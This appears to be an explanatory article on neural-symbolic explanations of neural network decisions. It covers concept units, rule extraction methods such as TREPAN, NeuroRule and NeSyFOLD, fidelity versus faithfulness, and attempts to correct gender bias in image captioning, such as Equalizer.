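# Neural-symbolic explanations of neural network decisions and their use in correcting biased reasoning

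## What is a neural-symbolic explanation, and what is it for?

A neural-symbolic explanation explains a neural network's decision in terms of named concepts and logical rules. Suppose a network sorts photographs into scenes such as bedroom, warehouse and ski resort, and labels one of them "bedroom". The explanation might be that the photograph contains a bed, and a room with a bed in it is a bedroom, so this is a bedroom. The network itself outputs only a label and a score, which it computes from the photograph using millions of numbers.

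A neural-symbolic (or neurosymbolic) system combines a neural network, which learns from data, with explicit symbols and rules. Early artificial intelligence programs were mostly symbolic, which means that people wrote their knowledge down as explicit facts and rules. MYCIN, an early medical program, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Such programs were easy to follow but handled noisy material like photographs badly, while neural networks handle it very well (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, *Symbols and Neurons*, 2026). *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet), which covers work up to mid-2026, excludes a language model's free-text account of its own answer unless a program can check or execute it.

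### The network and its internal features

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The scene classifier takes in the colour values of every pixel and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up and passes on the result, and the last layer gives a score for each scene. The weights are set by a training procedure, not by a person. It compares the network's answer on each photograph with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers therefore know the mathematics of the finished network exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour they observe.

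An internal feature is a pattern that a unit or group of units responds to strongly. Some of these patterns match things people have words for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier with 365 scene categories. For each of the 512 units in one late layer, they compared the parts of an image where the unit responded most strongly with the parts that a separate program had marked as any of 1,825 candidate concepts, such as airplane, snow or tree. Units matched 51 kinds of object, as well as object parts, materials and colours, although the training data contained no object labels.

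These units also affect the network's decisions. When Bau and colleagues switched off four of them, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 percent to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Switching off the 20 most important units lowered that accuracy to 53.5 percent but barely changed accuracy across all scenes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly reports that switching off a unit that responds to beds makes the network much worse on the scenes where beds matter.

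A concept is a human-named property of an input, such as "bed", that a system represents as a symbol. Matching a feature to a concept involves some judgement. For example, "airplane" is a fair but inexact name for what one unit in Bau and colleagues' network responds to. It was the unit's best match, but the unit's overlap with the airplanes in the scene photographs was only 9 percent. When used on its own to pick out airplanes in a different image collection, the same unit reached 85.6 percent accuracy.

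### Rules, knowledge bases and reasoners

A rule links concepts to a conclusion, as in "IF the photograph contains a bed, THEN the scene is a bedroom." A knowledge base stores facts and rules about how concepts relate, for example that a bed is furniture and a bedroom is an indoor place. A reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from the rules and the knowledge base. Given the concept "bed", it can use the rule and facts above to derive that the photograph shows furniture, a bedroom and an indoor place, and it can print the steps. The concepts and rules together form the symbolic layer.

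A knowledge base can also make explanations shorter. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, give the bare logical form. Let *p₁* stand for "oak", *p₂* for "maple", *q* for some further condition and *r* for the network's output. Two rules describe the network:

*p₁* ∧ *q* → *r* and *p₂* ∧ *q* → *r*

If the knowledge base contains the facts that oaks are trees and maples are trees (*p₁* → *p* and *p₂* → *p*), one rule can replace both:

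*p* ∧ *q* → *r*

The new rule is easier to read. It also applies to pines, which the two rules it replaces do not cover, and nobody has checked how the network handles pines.

Sarker and colleagues tried the approach on six photographs, three of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, each with a list of the objects in it. They linked the objects to a public knowledge base of about 25,000 terms and ran a program that searched for descriptions true of every outdoor photograph and no indoor one. It found ten, including "contains a window", "contains a road", "contains a building" and "contains no ceiling". The scene labels came with the photographs and were treated as if a network had produced them, but no network was involved. In a further trial, the program had to distinguish warehouses from workrooms. The absence of furniture was not enough, because the knowledge base does not class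 a shelf as furniture, so the explanation depended partly on how the knowledge base classified objects.

### Four kinds of system

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes four notions of explainable AI, which sort systems by what a user can learn about a decision.

- An **opaque** system gives its output and no insight into how it got there. The vendor may be keeping the workings secret, or the workings may tell an inspector nothing.
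- An **interpretable** system lets the user study the mathematics that leads from input to output. A regression model qualifies, since the user can compare the weights it gives to each feature. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network in this way.
- A **comprehensible** system emits symbols, usually words, along with its output. In their example the symbols name objects in a picture, and the user notices that objects of this sort often occur together in a factory.
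- A **truly explainable** system adds a reasoner and a knowledge base, and itself produces the line of reasoning from the symbols to the decision.

A comprehensible system need not be interpretable, and Doran and colleagues use the example of a doctor to show why both properties are useful. The doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level findings from the tests, without going into how the tests work. The same doctor can take colleagues through the technical path from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, so that they can check it. The right explanation therefore depends on the audience, which Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) later included in their definition of explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

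Doran and colleagues mainly criticize systems that output symbols but leave users to work out how those symbols explain the decision. Suppose the scene classifier returns "bedroom" with the words "bed", "lamp" and "curtain". One user concludes that the bed determined the classification. Another, who has seen many living rooms with sofa beds, attributes it to the combination of objects. The list is consistent with both explanations. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous because people with different background knowledge may infer different reasons for the same decision and each assume that their reason is the system's.

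A reasoner would settle the disagreement by printing a single argument, but it may not be the right one. If somebody outside the system wrote the knowledge base, the printed argument may lead sensibly from bed to bedroom and still differ from how the network reached its answer. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed taking the knowledge base from the network itself. The doctor example has the same problem. Doran and colleagues allow that a doctor may simplify an explanation for the patient's sake, which seems reasonable, but leaving out some of the reasons is different from replacing them with others.

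### Biased outcomes and biased rationales

The difference matters most when something is wrong with the decision. People use "bias" to mean two separate faults. One is a biased outcome, which is a pattern in the decisions themselves, such as a lender's model refusing one group of applicants more often than another. An auditor can find this by counting decisions, without knowing how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica did something close to this with COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and reported that its errors fell unequally across racial groups.

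The rationale for a decision is the set of features and rules on which it rests, and it is biased when it includes a feature that should not count. Biased outcomes and a biased rationale can each occur without the other. A lender's model might refuse one group more often solely because of income, which many people would accept as a reason. Or it might rely on an improper feature and still refuse both groups equally often in all the data anyone has checked.

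*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) gives the standard example of a biased rationale. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a pale background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Snow was a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a proper reason for it.

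They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image counted towards the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

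The experiment was small, its classifier was bad by design, and the students already knew what a misleading correlation was. The explanations only highlighted patches of the image, so they were not symbolic, and the students supplied the word "snow" themselves. A neural-symbolic explanation would state the rule IF snow, THEN wolf. A person would still have to judge that rule, because snow is a good reason for the scene classifier to answer "ski resort", so a list of forbidden features could not be enough on its own.

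Confounders also occur in data where nobody added them deliberately. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examines a classifier that separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, two similar breeds, and finds that the features it uses include grass and the tops of people's heads. Pasting a person into the corner of 60 photographs that the classifier had labelled as huskies lowered its average "husky" score from 0.377 to 0.265, level with its "malamute" score. A blank patch lowered the husky score only to 0.342.

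Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this sort of fault because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and share their confounders. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94.0 percent on posts from the collection it was trained on, but 57.3 percent on fresh web pages. The collection contained giveaways such as message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many of these from the training data, the classifier's score fell to 88.6 percent on the old collection and rose to 69.0 percent on the new pages.

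An explanation can also be a written rule, which people can check without training in machine learning. When Sarker and colleagues used their program to find what distinguished mountain scenes, one result was "contains a body of water", because all four mountain photographs happened to include a river or a lake. A reader can object that a mountain doesn't need to have water nearby.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

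Such an objection is useful only if the network actually uses the rule. Developers get rules in two broad ways. They can train the scene classifier as usual and then look for rules that reproduce its labels, which is called post-hoc explanation. They can also build the symbols in, so that the network only detects which objects are present and a reasoner chooses the scene. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies and classified 29 percent as extraction after training and 45 percent as hybrid designs, where symbols take part in the decision. In the other 26 percent, developers feed symbolic knowledge into the network, mostly during training, which may or may not produce an explanation.

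Even when symbolic rules are built into the model and make the decision, the network still supplies the concepts, and it can identify a "bed" for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

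Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the system reached its decision. They imagine a program that explains a text classifier's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would distrust answers with silly-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing about the classifier's reasons. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous in a courtroom. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with any other kind of explanation, because the judge will mistake the stated reasons for the real ones.

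Two measures need keeping apart here.

**Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same output as the network. If the rules and the scene classifier agree on 95 of 100 photographs, fidelity is 95 percent, even if both are wrong about some of those 95.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the decision. If a network classifies an image as an outdoor warehouse because the ceiling is missing, the explanation "It contains a road, so it is an outdoor warehouse" is unfaithful, no matter how often the road rule gives the same answer as the network.

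The warehouse photographs show that an explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. "Contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling" each sort all six photographs correctly, so each would have perfect fidelity to a network that did the same, but they are three different reasons. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that systems which give the same answers reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on evaluating explanations relies on this assumption. Researchers have other, indirect tests, but these also rest on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

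Advocates make three claims for neural-symbolic explanations. The first is that people can follow them. Bennetot and colleagues even call techniques that combine networks with symbols the most efficient way to explain a decision to non-technical users, but Stan and colleagues caution that a rule can be too long or badly presented, and that few studies have tested whether people understand the rules. The second claim is that the explanations expose biased rules, so someone who could not detect a network's reliance on snow by inspecting millions of weights can see it in a written rule. The third is that developers can use the rules to correct the network. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes letting users and domain experts do this too, by querying the network in a logical language and imposing a particular behaviour on it.

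## How would rules taken from the network itself explain and correct it?

In 2019 Bennetot and colleagues proposed a system that would extract symbolic knowledge from a trained network and use it first to explain the network's decisions, then to train a less biased network. They intend it for developers debugging their own models.

### Where the knowledge base comes from

This approach starts from the design of Doran and colleagues, in which a person supplies the knowledge base. Suppose a scene classifier detects a bed in a photograph but outputs "warehouse". A reasoner with the rule "a room with a bed in it is a bedroom" concludes "bedroom", and the mismatch alerts the developer to a mistake somewhere between the detected features and the label.

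Even when the network and the reasoner agree, the printed argument may not describe how the network reached its decision. It describes what the network should have learned, and would be the same if the classifier had relied on the wallpaper. Bennetot and colleagues also assume that a knowledge base supplied by the user cannot be wrong. That seems optimistic, since the public knowledge base that Sarker and colleagues used did not classify a shelf as furniture.

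A developer could instead discard the network's label and let the reasoner choose the scene from the detected features. The explanation would then match the decision, because the reasoner would produce both. Bennetot and colleagues object that this loses part of what the network can do, and that the explanation would still not cover why the network detected a bed.

They sort the possible designs by where the knowledge base comes from and which component gives the final output:

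| Final output comes from | Knowledge base from outside | Knowledge base from the network |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner | Does not explain the network; does not expose its reasoning mistakes | Explains the network; exposes its reasoning mistakes (their proposal) |
| The network | Does not explain the network; exposes its reasoning mistakes | No separate entry |

When the knowledge base comes from outside the network and the reasoner makes the decision, there is only one answer, so the developer has nothing to compare it with. The paper has no separate entry for the combination in which the network decides and the knowledge base is drawn from that network. Oddly, its worked example is of this kind, since the network writes the caption and the reasoner only explains it.

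Bennetot and colleagues derive two requirements. The knowledge base must emerge from the network, so that the symbols reflect what the network learned. The symbols must then constrain the network and improve its predictions. In practice this takes two networks. Developers extract rules from the first and use them to change how they train the second, for example through its starting weights or its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce.

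These requirements conflict. If the first network has learned that a park bench means an old person, a faithful knowledge base will contain that rule, and a second network built to respect the knowledge base would learn it too. Somebody has to decide that the rule is bad before the knowledge base can correct it. Bennetot and colleagues' example depends on such a decision, but they do not say who would make it.

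### The captioning example

The example concerns image captioning, in which a network describes a photograph one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the photograph and the words so far. Standard training rewards a high probability for the word that a human caption writer chose, regardless of which clues the network used to predict it. If the training photographs show old people on park benches more often than young adults, the network may come to rely on a bench as a clue for "senior", whoever is sitting there.

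Bennetot and colleagues propose using word embedding to find interchangeable words. The idea is that a network is most likely to overuse context when it chooses between such words. Word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. Applied to the network's labels, it might show that "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior" occur in much the same contexts as "person". The knowledge base would then record these four words as kinds of person.

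Training would then use two versions of each photograph, one complete and one with the person masked out. The network should give the four words equal probability when the person is masked and choose the right word when the photograph is complete.

The **confusion loss** serves the first aim. For a list of *J* words, the penalty on a masked photograph is

*C* = Σ (*p*(*b*) − 1/*J*)²

where *p*(*b*) is the probability of word *b* and the sum runs over the list. With four words, the formula compares each probability with 0.25. Suppose the bench is still visible and the network gives "senior" a probability of 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each. The penalty is (0.7 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.1 − 0.25)² = 0.2025 + 0.0675 = 0.27. If all four words have a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 0.

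The **confidence loss** serves the second aim. On the complete photograph, the penalty is

*F* = (total probability of the other listed words) / (probability of the right word + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right word has a probability of 0.6 and the others share 0.4, the penalty is about 0.67. At 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. If the right word gets only 0.1 and the others share the rest, it is about 9, so a confident mistake costs far more than mild doubt.

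Training minimises a weighted sum of these two losses and the standard one, which covers the rest of the caption, where the network may use context. Bennetot and colleagues hope that losses with a concrete meaning will make the network easier to explain, and this hope has some basis. A developer can read a confusion of 0.27 to mean that the network still leans heavily towards one word when the person is hidden, while the standard loss has no such everyday reading.

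The confusion formula has a flaw. When the photograph does not show what kind of person is present, the network is supposed to fall back on the general word "person". But if it outputs "person" with certainty, the four listed words all have a probability of zero, and the penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is almost as bad as jumping to "senior". The penalty can reach zero only if the network never outputs "person" at that point.

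### The study behind the losses

The original version avoids this problem. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced both losses in *Women also Snowboard* for a single pair of words, "man" and "woman". The confusion loss is the difference between the two words' probabilities on the masked photograph, so a network that outputs "person" receives no penalty. The confidence loss divides the probability of the wrong word by that of the right one. If "woman" is right and the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is only 0.4. They called a captioning network trained with both losses Equalizer.

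The photographs came from MSCOCO, a public collection in which each image has five captions written by people. Burns and colleagues labelled an image "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and "man" if the reverse was true. This gave roughly one image of a woman for every three of a man. To make the masked versions, the researchers filled MSCOCO's outlines of the people with each image's average colour.

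Equalizer confused men and women in 7.02 percent of the test images, compared with 12.83 percent for the same network with standard training. On a second test set, with 500 images of each gender, the error fell from 19.30 to 8.10 percent. Both losses contributed, since the error on the first set was 7.57 percent with the confidence loss alone and 9.62 percent with the confusion loss alone. Training the network on equal numbers of men and women left the error almost unchanged at 12.85 percent, perhaps because individual objects such as umbrellas still appeared more often with one gender.

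Equalizer improved results most for women, using a male word for 13.0 percent of them, compared with 34.1 percent for the standard network. About half of that drop came from more correct words and half from more neutral ones such as "person". For men, the main change was from correct words, which fell from 75.1 to 59.0 percent, to neutral ones, which rose from 20.7 to 36.4 percent. Burns and colleagues count a neutral word as better than a wrong guess, which is reasonable for this purpose, but a lower error rate does not mean that the network recognises everyone better.

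A shorter version of the study, also titled *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018), gives the ratio of captions that mention women to captions that mention men. The ratio was 0.466 in the human captions. The standard network exaggerated this imbalance, with a ratio of 0.265, while Equalizer's ratio was 0.437. On a balanced set, where the human ratio was 1.000, the standard network's ratio was 0.597 and Equalizer's was 0.973.

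Two further tests examined what the models based their gender words on. Hendricks and colleagues used heat maps to find the point in each image that mattered most for the gender word, and checked whether it lay on the person. It did in 40.7 percent of cases for the standard network and 48.7 percent for Equalizer. Both did better than a random point, which would lie on the person about a fifth of the time, but Equalizer's most important point was still off the person in about half the cases. When Burns and colleagues masked the people in the test images, they found that the confusion loss had reduced the bias from context but not removed it. Equalizer mentioned 1.98 men for every woman, compared with 3.45 without that loss.

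The balanced test set may also have been too easy. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* that it has equal numbers of men and women but doesn't account for which objects appear with them. In MSCOCO, 90 percent of the surfboard images contain only male surfers, so a network that guesses gender from surfboards does better on this test than on one that balances the genders for each object. When Tang and colleagues built such a test set, the average error of the captioning networks they tested rose from 7.7 to 12.1 percent.

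### Did Equalizer reduce bias overall?

All these results concern the gender word itself, but a caption can name the gender correctly and still be stereotyped in the rest of its wording. To test for this, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, removed the gender words from each caption and trained a separate classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. If the classifier guesses correctly more often and more confidently on a network's captions than on human ones, the network has amplified the bias.

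Their score combines how often the classifier is right with how confident it is, so pure guessing gives 25 (right half the time, at 50 percent confidence). Human captions scored 39.5, so people's descriptions already reveal gender. The standard network used as Equalizer's baseline scored 46.7, and Equalizer scored 51.3. Subtracting the human score gives an amplification of 7.2 for the standard network and 11.8 for Equalizer, the highest of the nine networks in the audit. Equalizer again made fewer gender errors than the standard network (7.7 percent against 12.9), and it did not increase racial bias.

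Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) suggest in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* that the effort to get the gender right pushed Equalizer towards words associated with that gender, even when the image does not show what they describe. For one photograph of a woman, the standard network wrote "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water", while Equalizer wrote "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". Equalizer got the gender right, but the rest of its caption was more stereotyped.

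Hirota and colleagues' 2023 paper distinguishes bias in which the context determines the gender word, as when a surfboard leads to "man", from bias in which the gender determines the context words, as when "woman" leads to "bikini". Equalizer's losses apply only where the gender word appears, so they address the first kind but do not constrain the words that follow. When Hirota and colleagues reran Equalizer with its creators' code, errors fell from 14.6 to 7.8 percent, but amplification rose from 1.4 to 6.8. Their own method trains a second network to rewrite finished captions, using captions they had deliberately made more biased. It lowered errors to 5.1 percent and amplification to 0.4, so reducing one kind of bias does not have to increase the other.

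The size of the side effect depends on the measure used. In the 2022 audit, an older measure that only counts how often words and genders occur together improved from 6.07 to 5.08. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, criticise the classifier-based score because it changes with the language encoder, which converts captions into numbers for the classifier. The score also gives a single figure for both kinds of bias.

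Nair and colleagues therefore score each direction separately on a scale from −100 to 100, where negative values mean less bias than in human captions. Equalizer slightly lowered the objects-to-gender score, from 27.43 to 25.52, but raised the gender-to-objects score from −43.66 to −8.87. By this measure, Equalizer's object words are still less biased than people's, which contradicts the idea of a network that amplifies human bias. But Equalizer lost most of the plain network's advantage over the human captions. The comparison is a little unfair to Equalizer, because the plain network here lacked the extra training on images of men and women that Equalizer's original baseline had received.

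The audits differ on how biased Equalizer is. It corrected the gender word in captions, but both audits find that the other words in its captions became more gendered than the uncorrected network's.

### Does the proposal meet its own requirements?

The losses in the 2019 proposal generalise Equalizer's and also apply only where a listed word appears, so they probably have a similar side effect. This is unconfirmed because Bennetot and colleagues left the evaluation to future work. Their paper reports no experiment, error rate, fidelity figure or user test.

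The first requirement was that the knowledge base should emerge from the network, but in the example it comes from word embedding applied to the labels. Elsewhere in the paper, Bennetot and colleagues say it is built directly on the training data. Two networks trained on the same captions would therefore get the same list of words, even if one identified seniors by their faces and the other by the bench. The list shows where a bias could arise, which may help a developer, but it contains no rule linking benches to seniors and no evidence that the network uses one.

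A smaller problem is that the words on the list overlap, since a senior can be a man and a boy can be a teenager. If the human caption contains "man", the confidence loss penalises any probability the network gives to "senior", although both words may be correct.

The sample explanation has the same gap. In it, the system reports that it recognises a person, that a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that it has managed to determine the type, "so I am confident: this is a [man]". This gives the network's conclusion and its confidence, but no reason for choosing "man", such as a face, clothes or a bench. A network that had relied entirely on the bench could produce the same explanation with "senior" in place of "man", and the reader could not tell that it had used only the bench.

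Under the second requirement, the symbols would constrain the network in a limited sense, since the list determines which words the new losses apply to. The correction comes from the masks. A person has decided that the area inside the outline is proper evidence and everything outside it is not, and the two requirements did not specify who should make this judgement. It is open to dispute even for gender. Burns and colleagues note that their network may use clothing such as dresses, which lies inside the outline, and that this may not be appropriate for every application.

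The criticism of outside knowledge bases still holds, since it does not depend on the captioning example. To meet the first requirement, a proposal would need to draw its rules from the network's internal features, or at least from its behaviour.

### Greybox XAI

After a 2021 follow-up that corrected a network with an expert-made knowledge graph, three of the four researchers took a different approach in *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022). *Greybox XAI* describes the 2019 idea only as a way to show what the network is confident or confused about. The newer method instead gives a reason for each decision by having a simple, readable model make it.

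The system first uses a neural network to mark the parts of an object in a photograph, such as the arches and columns of a building. A program then reduces the marked image to a list of ones and zeros showing whether each part is present. A logistic regression adds up the weights of the parts that are present to choose the class, and the explanation lists those parts and their weights. The researchers built the knowledge base from the part labels in the data set, not from inside the network or from an outside expert's rules alone.

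They tested Greybox XAI on about 1,500 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with labels for 15 kinds of parts. It chose the right style for 94.04 percent of the monuments, compared with 96.48 percent for the best opaque network. On a second data set of everyday objects, the figures were 88.30 and 90.85 percent. A classifier that applied art historians' rules to the monuments without any training was right for only 54.79 percent, partly because real buildings often lack some of the parts their style is supposed to have.

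The logistic regression reached 97.65 percent when it used the human part labels, so the main weakness is the network that detects the parts. When that network marks a part that isn't there, the system can give a wrong answer and still explain it clearly.

The weights also let a reader who knows some architecture find a doubtful rule, which the 2019 explanation did not. Baroque and Renaissance buildings share rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes. These parts have weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10 for Baroque, a total of 0.30, and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 for Renaissance, a total of 0.06. If the network detects only these three parts, the system answers "Baroque", although by the art historians' rules the building could just as well be Renaissance.

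In 2019 Bennetot and colleagues considered and rejected this kind of design, in which the reasoner works only from detected features, because it could not explain why the network detected them. Greybox XAI still has this limitation. It can report that it chose "Gothic" because of a pointed arch, but it cannot explain why the network detected a pointed arch there. The detection may depend on a confounder such as the colour of the stone.

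It also fails the second requirement, because the logistic regression cannot yet correct the network. Reducing the marked image to ones and zeros blocks the error signal that training would have to send back from the regression to the network. In 2022, Bennetot and colleagues suggested, as future work, that the weights could guide the network toward the parts that matter most.

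## How are rules read out of a trained network?

Rule extraction methods derive a set of rules from a trained network, and there are two main kinds. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its answers. Decompositional methods derive them from the network's weights or from its activations, which are the numbers that its units produce for a given input.

Some extracted rules link inputs to outputs and leave out everything in between. Others can refer to internal units, which brings them closer to how the network reaches its decision, but someone then has to find out what each unit responds to.

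### Fitting rules to the network's answers

The best-known early black-box method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN sends inputs to the network, records the answers and grows a decision tree that imitates them. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, and each path from the first test to a final answer is one IF–THEN rule. In a doctoral thesis on the method, Craven (1996) treats extraction as an ordinary learning task in which the answers come from the network instead of a data set. TREPAN therefore does not depend on a particular network design.

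The approach has changed little since. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, trained a small network to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, using 569 cases with 30 measurements each. They then extracted rules in three steps:

1. They took the network's answers, not the true diagnoses, as the target.
2. A program fitted a decision tree to those answers, splitting the cases at each step by a threshold on one measurement.
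3. The program wrote out each path through the tree as a rule, which gave 14 rules.

Step 3 is exact because the rules and the tree always give the same answer. The approximation happens in step 2, so the rules' fidelity to the network depends on how closely the tree imitates it.

The network diagnosed 94 percent of the test cases correctly, and the 14 rules 89 percent. Alsowail and colleagues then removed rules one at a time. Removing one rule for benign tumours cut accuracy to 36 percent, while removing any one of eight others barely changed it. Removing three harmful rules together raised accuracy to 92 percent, and a different selection method reached the same figure with four rules. On a larger diabetes data set, cutting the rules from 31 to eight raised accuracy from 72 to 73 percent, compared with 77 percent for the network.

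These are good results for a diagnostic tool, but they are harder to judge as an explanation of the network. Alsowail and colleagues chose which rules to keep mainly by their effect on accuracy, and they define fidelity but do not report a value for it. A rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers accuracy and so may be removed, even though it describes the network correctly.

### NeuroRule

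*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces the decision tree with artificial evolution. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the same answer as the network. It recombines the better rule sets, alters them at random and repeats this for 200 generations. A second score can reward rule sets with fewer conditions, where a condition is a single comparison such as "age > 60".

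The second score made the rule sets much shorter. In one test on heart disease data, the average rule set shrank from 132 conditions to 7, while its accuracy fell from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. In a test on diabetes data, it shrank from 197 conditions to 10, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 71.3 percent. Most of the conditions in the long rule sets evidently added little accuracy.

Kodavanti and colleagues also trained the network only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the range, then tested both the network and the rules on patients with extreme values. In one breast cancer test, the network correctly classified 75.9 percent of the extreme patients, and the short rule sets correctly classified 92.5 percent.

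The paper presents this as a sign that the rules capture general principles, which they may well do. But two classifiers whose accuracy differs by 16.6 points must disagree on at least 16.6 percent of patients, so the rules' fidelity to the network was at most 83.4 percent on this group. On the ordinary patients, where the network made no mistakes, fidelity must equal the rules' accuracy, which was 94.7 percent. The paper does not report fidelity on test patients, although the evolution optimises agreement with the network.

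Kodavanti and colleagues also ran the same evolutionary program on the true diagnoses, without using the network. In the same breast cancer test, the resulting rule sets correctly classified 95.3 percent of the ordinary patients and 92.2 percent of the extreme ones, with three conditions on average. So a short, accurate rule set may mostly describe the tumours rather than the network.

When a developer has the network but not its training data, NeuroRule generates random inputs within the range of each measurement and records the network's outputs. Rule sets based on these inputs did worse on real patients. In one heart disease test, their accuracy on ordinary patients was 83.5 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for rules based on real patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that many random inputs resemble no real patient, and that the network is unreliable on them because it had few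 similar examples to learn from. Fidelity figures depend on which inputs the researchers count, because a rule set can match the network well on real patients and badly on random inputs, or the reverse.

### Reading weights and activations

The decompositional approach is older than TREPAN. KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) started from roughly correct rules written by an expert. A program used these rules to set the network's units, connections and starting weights. Training on examples then adjusted the weights, and another program translated the trained network back into rules.

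Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the translation step on problems from molecular biology. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network and better than those from a program that revised the expert's rules directly. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also found them better than rules from earlier extraction methods. But KBANN had an advantage most networks lack, because its units came from the expert's rules and so had known meanings from the start.

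Later methods dealt with networks that had not been built from rules. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two. DeepRED works through a deep network layer by layer, using decision trees to describe what the hidden units do. ECLAIRE has the same goal but scales better to large networks.

Extracting rules layer by layer is difficult because each layer's rules refer to units in the layer before. To get a rule about the inputs, a program has to replace each unit with the rule for that unit, and repeat this layer by layer back to the inputs. If every condition expands into three at each layer, one condition at the output becomes 3⁵ = 243 conditions after five layers.

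*NEUROLOGIC*, a 2026 paper, reports that methods of this kind still work mostly on small, fully connected networks. It proposes building rules from the units of any single layer, without rewriting the layers below. It tries this on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that classifies text as positive or negative. The drawback is that the rules describe internal units, so someone has to work out what those units mean.

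### NeSyFOLD

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) makes the same trade-off for image classifiers. It starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which contains filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. NeSyFOLD uses only the filters in the last convolutional layer, the kind of units that Bau and colleagues had matched to snow, trees and airplanes.

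The program runs every training image through the network and collects the feature maps. It then reduces each map to one number, the norm, by squaring the values, adding them up and taking the square root. A map with the values 1, 2, 2 and 4 has a norm of √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The norm shows how strongly the filter responded but not where in the image, so a rule can require a bed and a lamp but can't require the lamp to be beside the bed.

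Next, the program turns each norm into "on" or "off" by comparing it with a threshold. Each filter *k* has its own:

*θₖ* = *α* × (mean of the filter's norms) + *γ* × (standard deviation of the norms)

Padalkar and colleagues set *α* to 0.6 and *γ* to 0.7. Suppose a filter's norms for four training images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √((9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4) = √5 ≈ 2.24. The threshold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.7 × 2.24 ≈ 4.57, so the filter is on for the last two images and off for the first two.

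This step discards information, since the images with norms of 6 and 8 get the same value and those with norms of 4 and 6 get opposite values. The formula also doesn't guarantee that a filter separates the images. If the four norms were 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1, the threshold would be about 3.05 and the filter would be on for every image.

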